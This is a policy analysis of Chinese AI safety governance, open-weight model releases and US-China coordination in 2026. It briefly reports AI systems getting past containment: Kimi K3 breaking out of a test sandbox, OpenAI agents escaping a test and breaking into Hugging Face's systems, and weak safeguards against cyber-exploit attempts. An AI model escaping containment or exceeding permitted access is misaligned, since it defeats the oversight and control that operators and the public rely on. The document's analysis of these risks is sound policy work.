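Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still needed routine specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

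Chinese institutions also differ on how urgent the problem is. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 because it judged this unlikely in the near term. In July 2026, President Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". His words certainly cover an AI system that escapes its operators, and they may also refer to political control of the technology, which the Party wants too.

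### Emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues point out that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide for companies that provide generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and covers four phases, from preparation to recovery. It also recommends automatic monitoring of user prompts and model outputs.

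According to AI Safety in China, the guide doesn't explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. It also suits a hosted chatbot better than an open-weight model. A company that runs its own chatbot can notice an attack and cut off the attacker, but a Chinese developer may never hear that someone in another country has misused a downloaded copy of its model.

Foreign reporting rules have the same weakness, because developers can't report incidents they don't know about. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

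### Developers' own policies

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and test them throughout their use. An updated version in July 2025 also covered misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a more exact scheme the same month. It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should add protection and oversight, and "red lines", at which the developer may have to stop development or cancel release. A model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The scheme is a template that no company has to adopt.

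Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require such policies from all developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. Each developer would decide in advance which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if it found them. The policies would be most useful if outsiders could see the test results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not published the results.

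Companies have paid more attention to these risks in 2026. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by its founder Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in the autumn that Z.ai (Zhipu) had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, the start-up Moonshot AI was curbing the use of its Kimi model for cyberattacks, and ByteDance had a new safety department.

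### What is binding

| Measure | Legal force | Bearing on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | Assessment before public launch, mainly of content |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised 2025 | Binding, but with no new duties for AI developers | Mentions AI risk monitoring |
| National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Government plan | Lists AI among the dangers to monitor |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Guidelines, with stricter rules possible in sensitive fields | Developers should detect, block and recover from improper actions |
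| AI Safety Governance Framework | Advice | Weapons, open-weight models, loss of control |
| TC260 emergency guide, 2025 | Advice | Preparation for and response to incidents |
| Company commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary | Testing before and after release |

The binding rules cover severe risks least, and the documents that cover them most fully are advisory. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI and instead maintains its influence through TC260's yearly framework.

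Voluntary guidance can gain force in China, as the chatbot standard did when regulators began using it in model filing. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick for companies even though it isn't compulsory. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, but they don't expect severe risks to replace political content as regulators' top concern.

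### Do applications take chips from the most capable models?

A company that uses its chips to serve customers can't use the same chips to train a new model. If AI+ increases demand for AI services, it could therefore slow the development of the most capable Chinese models and delay their most dangerous abilities.

Chips are scarce. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Liang also said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, the leading American maker. When Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in July, demand overwhelmed its computing capacity, and the company stopped taking new subscribers within three days, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing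 the race*.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that China's leadership treats applications and frontier research as mutually reinforcing, and has not chosen the first over the second. Wide use brings revenue and political support, which help fund better models. Since 2020, Beijing's city government has backed an institute for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025.

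The State Council plan partly supports Johnson, since it also calls for stronger basic models and very large computing clusters. But its numerical targets concern the use of devices and agents. A country could reach 90 percent use with ordinary agents, so Johnson goes too far in concluding that the plan in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark.

Whether applications help or hinder frontier research depends on how fast the supply of chips grows. Suppose a company uses a share *t*₀ of its chips for training, and customer demand reduces that share to *t*₁. To keep the same amount of training, its total stock of chips must grow by

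*t*₀/*t*₁ − 1

If the share falls from 50 to 30 percent, the company needs 67 percent more chips in total to keep the same number on that use. A company that can freely buy chips may easily get them with its new revenue. Chinese companies face American export controls and limited domestic production, so the two uses compete for chips even if the leadership wants both.

Slower progress would give China more time to prepare. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports a consensus in Silicon Valley that the leading Chinese open models are about six months behind the leading American ones. Liang's two years referred to computing power, which is only one factor in a model's quality. Chinese experts told Webster that Americans would probably encounter new dangers first, so Chinese officials could watch and react.

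But being behind can also make developers complacent. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks" themselves. By the time he said this, a Chinese model had already bypassed the limits of a test environment. A company short of chips may also do less safety testing, because testing needs computing power too.

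The shortage also gives a company that can't serve all its customers more reason to publish the model and let them run it on their own chips, which partly cancels any benefit.

### A few models in many institutions

Wide adoption becomes more dangerous if most institutions rely on the same few models. An attacker who finds a hidden instruction that defeats one model could use it against hospitals, utilities and government offices at once.

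China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that Thorbecke cites, but this count overstates their variety because developers often build new models from existing ones. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Products built on the same model may share its flaws, even if they have different names.

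A better measure is the chance that two institutions picked at random depend on the same base model. If each model *i* has a share *sᵢ* of the institutions, that chance is

Σ *sᵢ*²

Suppose five base models have shares of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. The chance that two randomly chosen deployments use the same base model is then 0.325, or about one in three, roughly what it would be if three models had equal shares. Nobody has published the real shares for Chinese hospitals or offices, so the actual figure could be higher or lower.

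However, popular models also get more scrutiny. Thousands of users may find a flaw in Qwen that nobody would notice in a hospital's homemade model, and one fix can then help them all. This applies mainly to hosted services, because institutions that run their own copies have to install the fix themselves, and developers of derivative models have to adapt it first.

The harm a shared flaw can do also depends on what the model controls. If 10,000 offices use the same model to draft memos, a flaw may cause embarrassment or leak documents, but it is unlikely to kill many people. The danger is much greater if those offices give agents control over payments, power supplies or medical equipment. To reduce severe risks, limiting what agents can do is therefore probably more urgent than increasing the variety of models.

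### The spread of Chinese models abroad

The State Council plan calls for rewarding open-source contributions and influential international projects. Chinese companies have been publishing some of their best work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and led a popular ranking for one kind of programming within a day of its launch, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Moonshot uploaded the model's full weights on 27 July.

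Chinese open models are already widely used abroad. Cheung and Wang report that their downloads passed those of American open models in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concluded that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have matched or even passed their foreign rivals in ability and adoption. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times and never deploy it, while a single copy can serve millions of people.

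Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 the debate in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models by country of origin and to requiring origin labels. The American government had no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. A ban or a label would also need a way to treat derivatives, such as a company's own product built on a Chinese model.

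Price and flexibility explain much of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models. Webster describes the leading ones as cheaper than closed American models. Users can also adapt them and run them on their own servers without sending any data to China. The remaining risks are hidden flaws, weak safeguards and dependence on a foreign developer for the next version.

A foreign company that downloads a Chinese model's weights doesn't go through China's model filing. The filing offers limited protection against severe risks, because a model could pass all the tests and still help someone attack a computer network. The foreign user mainly loses the supervision that comes with a hosted service, such as filters, logs and the provider's power to block an account.

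### Safety evaluations in 2026

Outside testers found weak safeguards in Chinese models, although American models were still stronger in the most dangerous abilities. American and British government evaluators rated the latest Chinese models significantly behind the best American models at cyberattacks. But they also found that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development" (quoted in Webster).

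The gap may be smaller for other tasks. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 as able to match the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Kimi K3 also got past the limits of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model during tests. The Straits Times reports that the sandbox belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, while Thorbecke credits the finding to an American company, Frontier Security. Both accounts can be true if the company tested the model in the institute's sandbox. American models have also escaped from test environments, but anyone can now run Kimi K3 with weaker containment than the testers used.

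Chinese testers have also found problems. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2025 CAICT, the government-affiliated institute, tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high-risk. AI Safety in China, apparently describing the same tests, adds that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Concordia AI, which runs a platform for monitoring frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The August results came from a new version of the platform, launched in July, so part of the rise could reflect a change in method.

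### Who could use a released model to cause harm

An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because few people have the computing power to run them at a dangerous scale. The United States, the only country with that much computing power, has stronger models of its own.

The size of Kimi K3 partly supports this argument. If each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes up four bits, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, and a user would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load the model. Webster estimates that the hardware for running the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. But an attacker can rent chips for a few days, and may need only a smaller model.

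Webster adds that an attacker also needs skill and a motive, and must lack an equally good tool already. The number of new attackers that a release creates is roughly

*M* × *s* × *c* × *n*

where *M* is the number of people with a motive, *s* the share with enough skill, *c* the share of those with enough computing power, and *n* the share of the remainder who had no equivalent tool before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have a motive, 1 percent of them have the skill, half of those can get the chips, and a fifth of the remainder had no good alternative. The release then creates 10 new attackers. If the model lowers the skill needed so that 10 percent have enough, the number rises to 100. The reassuring argument about unskilled attackers therefore weakens as models improve, because a better model supplies some of the missing skill.

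Building a biological weapon takes laboratories and materials as well as advice, which should keep the number of capable attackers low for now. But one successful attack could kill a very large number of people, so even a small increase in capable attackers would matter. Webster thinks a proof of concept, preferably in a laboratory, could persuade Chinese leaders to tighten control.

### The benefits of open release

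Open weights also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2 because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for this work. A model that will discuss attack methods helps both investigators and attackers, and a developer who publishes its weights can't control which of them uses it.

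Researchers can study an open-weight model without relying on what its maker chooses to disclose. A hospital or ministry can run it offline and keep confidential data in the building. Nobody can cut off access to the model, which matters to the Chinese government as well as to foreign users. Poorer countries can build services in their own languages without paying an American company for every request.

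These benefits reach many people every day, while the severe risks might never materialise. That favours releasing most models openly. It is a weaker reason to publish the most capable model as soon as it is ready, because developers could give defenders early access and publish the weights some months later. Ordinary users would lose little from the delay, since the previous open models would remain available.

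### How much AI+ adds

The move to open weights began before the State Council's AI+ plan. The government had made open-source code a priority in its 2021 five-year plan, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, and DeepSeek published R1 seven months before the AI+ plan. A Zhipu manager said that R1's success persuaded the company to open its own flagship model, since openness brought fame and some business. The manager also said that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's closed service.

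Companies also close their models when it serves their interests. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then returned to open release with Qwen 3.8 and sought a share of the revenue from other firms that host it. At Moonshot, researchers preferred open release, but the marketing team wanted the higher income from a closed model. AI+ strengthens the case for openness in such disputes but probably isn't the deciding factor.

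The plan influences agents more directly because it sets targets for their use. An agent with access to real systems can do more damage than a chatbot if it escapes control or an attacker takes it over. On balance, AI+ seems more likely to raise severe risks than to lower them. Slower frontier progress might offset this, but it results mainly from the chip shortage, which would exist without the plan.

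### Limits on release

Chinese officials and scholars have begun to discuss which models should stay closed. At a Supreme People's Court meeting in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

1. Developers would file basic, general-purpose models and publish them.
2. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls.
3. Models that bear on national security would in principle stay closed.

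Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Taken literally, the ban on helping find weaknesses would cover most good coding models, since programmers also need to find weaknesses to fix them. A workable rule would need to specify how much help a model could give before its release was banned.

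Reuters reported in July that China's Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. By late October, China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight".

The government can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, so Webster infers that officials did not regard the release of Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They may have judged correctly on the evidence they had. But if someone discovers a dangerous use for Kimi K3 next year, officials can restrict only later models, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

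## What the record implies for international coordination

Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, people in any country can use them, so other governments have a stake in what China allows. China has joined several international arrangements on AI, but as far as is publicly known, none lets outsiders check what Chinese developers do.

### What exists at the end of 2026

| Arrangement | Date | What it commits anyone to |
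|---|---|---|
| US-China statement in Lima | November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | Nothing |
| AI+ document, part on global cooperation | August 2025 | Chinese ministries support the UN's role |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Members cooperate towards general aims |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Both governments meet and set up the channel |
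| US-China understanding on military AI | November 2026 | By the American account, human involvement in major military actions |

In the AI+ document, the State Council calls the United Nations the "primary channel" for governing AI and wants countries to assess the risks of AI applications together. These are instructions to Chinese officials, so no foreign government can hold China to them.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative that Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says WAICO aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions neither limits on AI systems nor inspections. Eight more countries soon joined, but WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance when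 SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* appeared.

China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO sits outside the UN system. This seems at odds with the AI+ document. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier initiative by Xi, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's membership is a bigger problem for safety, because the founders include no major Western democracy and an agreement on the most capable models would need the United States.

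The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, dates the association's founding to June 2025. But CnAISDA had already appeared in public at the Paris AI summit that February. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. They can talk to foreign researchers but can't order a Chinese company to test a model or delay its release.

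### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted to manage specific risks.

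That channel lapsed when the American administration changed. In July 2026 the Lima statement on nuclear weapons was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Officials held the first session that September during their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Most researchers use that word for AI far beyond human ability, so officials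 will need to agree on which incidents the channel covers.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

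Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military understanding. Xi may well have agreed to one. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work, and it would be easy to dispute later because only the US has described it.

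Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks gives officials regular contact, and also makes it easier for either side to trade a safety measure for a tariff cut. The NDRC, CAC and MIIT supported the Chinese delegation in the earlier dialogue, and they would have to carry out most agreements on AI. The CAC matters especially for any exchange on testing, because it runs model filing.

### A few developers or many users

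China's domestic record suggests that Beijing could more easily keep an agreement on what a few large developers may train or release than one on how hospitals, offices and factories use AI. The CAC held back large language models for most of 2023, the government slowed every high-speed train within weeks of the Wenzhou collision, and officials reportedly froze new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan outage. Each case involved a small number of organisations that needed the state's permission. The state had far more trouble regulating thousands of coal mines and online lenders.

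Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each of *n* organisations obeys a rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance that all obey = *pⁿ*

expected number of violators = *n*(1 − *p*)

Suppose *p*, the chance that each developer or office obeys the rule, is 99 percent. With 10 developers, there is a 90 percent chance that all of them obey. With 10,000 offices, about 100 will break the rule.

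However, one agreement can work with many more violators than the other. If 100 of 10,000 offices skip a human check, the harm will usually be limited, and the other 9,900 will still be safer. But a single developer could defeat the purpose of a limit on developers by publishing a model able to help with a biological attack. Such a limit would be easier to keep, but near-total compliance might not be enough.

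### Cases that do not fit

The Ministry of Railways was a single, visible operator, and it still ran trains on faulty signalling until the Wenzhou collision. Operators of large, legal coal mines also kept hiding accidents after a national regulator took over their supervision. Having few operators makes a rule easier to enforce if the government wants to enforce it, but it helps little when officials share the operators' goals, and Beijing wants its leading AI developers to succeed.

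The OpenClaw episode raises a similar doubt. The cloud companies that installed the agent for the public were large, visible firms, but Beijing gave them only recommendations.

Other cases suggest that rules on everyday use could work. Coal mining became much safer despite its many operators, partly because the government closed small mines. Officials can also reach many users through a few suppliers, such as carmakers and app stores. An agreement on labelling AI-generated content, for example, could bind model providers and large platforms without involving every office that uses their products.

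A hundred robotaxis stopped in traffic are highly visible, but a company can train a dangerous model in a data centre and use it internally without the public noticing. The domestic cases support only the narrower claim that Beijing can stop a few operators quickly when it knows what they are doing and wants them to stop. An international agreement would need a way to supply that knowledge. None of the cases tests whether Beijing would restrain a leading developer because it had promised a foreign government to do so.

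### What regulators hold and what they could share

The CAC does not publish the company self-assessments, blocked keywords or test questions in its files on each model. The files contain companies' trade secrets, and the keyword lists would show in detail what the state censors, so China is unlikely to give the files to foreign inspectors.

An inspector who read every file would still be unable to answer the most important questions, such as whether any Chinese model could help someone build a weapon. A company could keep its most capable system in the laboratory without filing it, and the tests for public models mostly look for prohibited content.

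In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that governments coordinate on AI in stages. They would start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

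Washington and Beijing have understandably started with the alerts, which require less trust than inspections. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant in unofficial US-China discussions, describes the dialogue as based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. A Chinese expert quoted by aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work such as exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises. She also warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, a risk that gives both sides a selfish reason to send honest alerts.

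They could also use the channel to check each other's honesty. Suppose American investigators independently discover 20 serious incidents that began with Chinese systems, and China has reported 5 of them. That would suggest that China reports about a quarter of its incidents. The true share would probably be lower, since officials are more likely to report incidents the other side can see. China could run the same check on the United States.

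Some officials hid coal-mine deaths when exceeding the permitted number could lose them a promotion. A government that faced new sanctions after every alert would likewise soon stop sending them. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point.

Test methods should be easier to share than filing data, because they need not reveal anything about particular companies. Both governments could run the same test on the same open-weight model and compare the results. A large difference would mean at least one was testing badly. They would have to keep the exact questions from developers. Each would also have to withhold tests that would teach the other how to attack computers or make a weapon.

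Open weights let outsiders test a model without any agreement. American and British evaluators have tested Kimi K3, and anyone else can repeat their work on the same model. Outsiders can run such tests only after the developer has released the model, and China can't examine the weights of closed American models in this way.

### Do adoption targets drive a race?

Some critics of rapid adoption fear a race in which governments loosen their safety rules because China is adopting AI so quickly. There is good evidence of competitive pressure, but less evidence that China's adoption causes it.

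Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These remarks concern the power of Chinese models and would apply about equally whether 30 or 70 percent of Chinese factories used AI.

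China is the clearest example of a government loosening its rules under pressure. It softened its rules on generative AI in response to ChatGPT, a rival's model.

Each government can also use the other as an excuse. Before his September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Singer told ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

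AI+ could add to competitive pressure later if wide use gives Chinese developers the money and data to build much stronger models. But its focus on applications could also allow for an agreement. Ordinary agents are enough to meet the AI+ targets, so a limit on the most capable systems need not prevent China from meeting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again, which weakens the claim that no competitor can risk stopping.

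The hard part would be where to set the limit. Suppose the best American models score 100 on some scale of ability and the best Chinese models score 80:

| Limit | Likely objection |
|---|---|
| Each country stops at its current level | China stays behind permanently |
| Both stop at 90 | Only American developers have to withdraw models |
| Both stop at 120 | China can catch up while American developers wait |

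A ceiling of 120 looks the most negotiable because nobody has to give up an existing model. The United States would still have to accept losing its lead, and it might do so only if it feared the next generation of models more than parity with China.

American export controls make this bargain harder. Roytburg describes looser chip controls as one of Xi's top requests in September, but the Commerce Department tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A Chinese negotiator could easily see a limit on training as another chip control.

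### Reading China's intentions

In its July 2026 memo, MIRI argues that China has consistently shown willingness to cooperate on AI governance since at least 2017. Its evidence is a set of statements, many by very senior people. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe threat that people ignore. In 2023, China's ambassador to the UN said humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". China and the United States also both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety that year.

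This evidence is most persuasive in its consistency. Chinese leaders have used similar language for years, to foreign and domestic audiences, and through large changes in China's AI industry. In a July 2026 speech, Xi explicitly mentioned preventing a loss of control. Leaders who thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to keep raising it at home, where officials treat their words as instructions.

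MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements, and its memo contains no evidence about what China has done. Some of the strongest quotations come from people who do not speak for the government. Yi Zeng, a scientist in CnAISDA's leadership, signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, but the government's State Council published a plan to put AI almost everywhere.

A sceptic of coordination could point to China's conduct. TC260's governance framework covers severe risks in detail but is only advisory, and the government has let companies publish very capable models with weak safeguards. Five months after the Wuhan outage, Baidu had still not explained it, although an official had promised that the findings would be public. If Chinese passengers can't learn why their taxis stopped, foreign governments have reason to doubt that they would get a full account of a more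 embarrassing failure. Beijing also benefits from talking about cooperation. Roytburg observes that Xi's language on human control lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party while it courts developing countries.

Much of the sceptic's case also applies to Washington. The Geneva channel lapsed after an American election, and Trump has rejected global rules more openly than any Chinese leader has. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether an agreement would outlast the president who signed it. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should go ahead alongside competition.

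On present evidence, China's statements are a fair guide to what it might sign, but its conduct better predicts what it would enforce. The statements make a narrow agreement worth pursuing, but not one that relies on trust, because Beijing has not yet made a significant sacrifice for AI safety abroad. It could do so by requiring tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, or by reporting an embarrassing incident that Washington had not already discovered. Trump and Xi could take an easier step when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December by publishing a shared definition of the incidents that each side must report.
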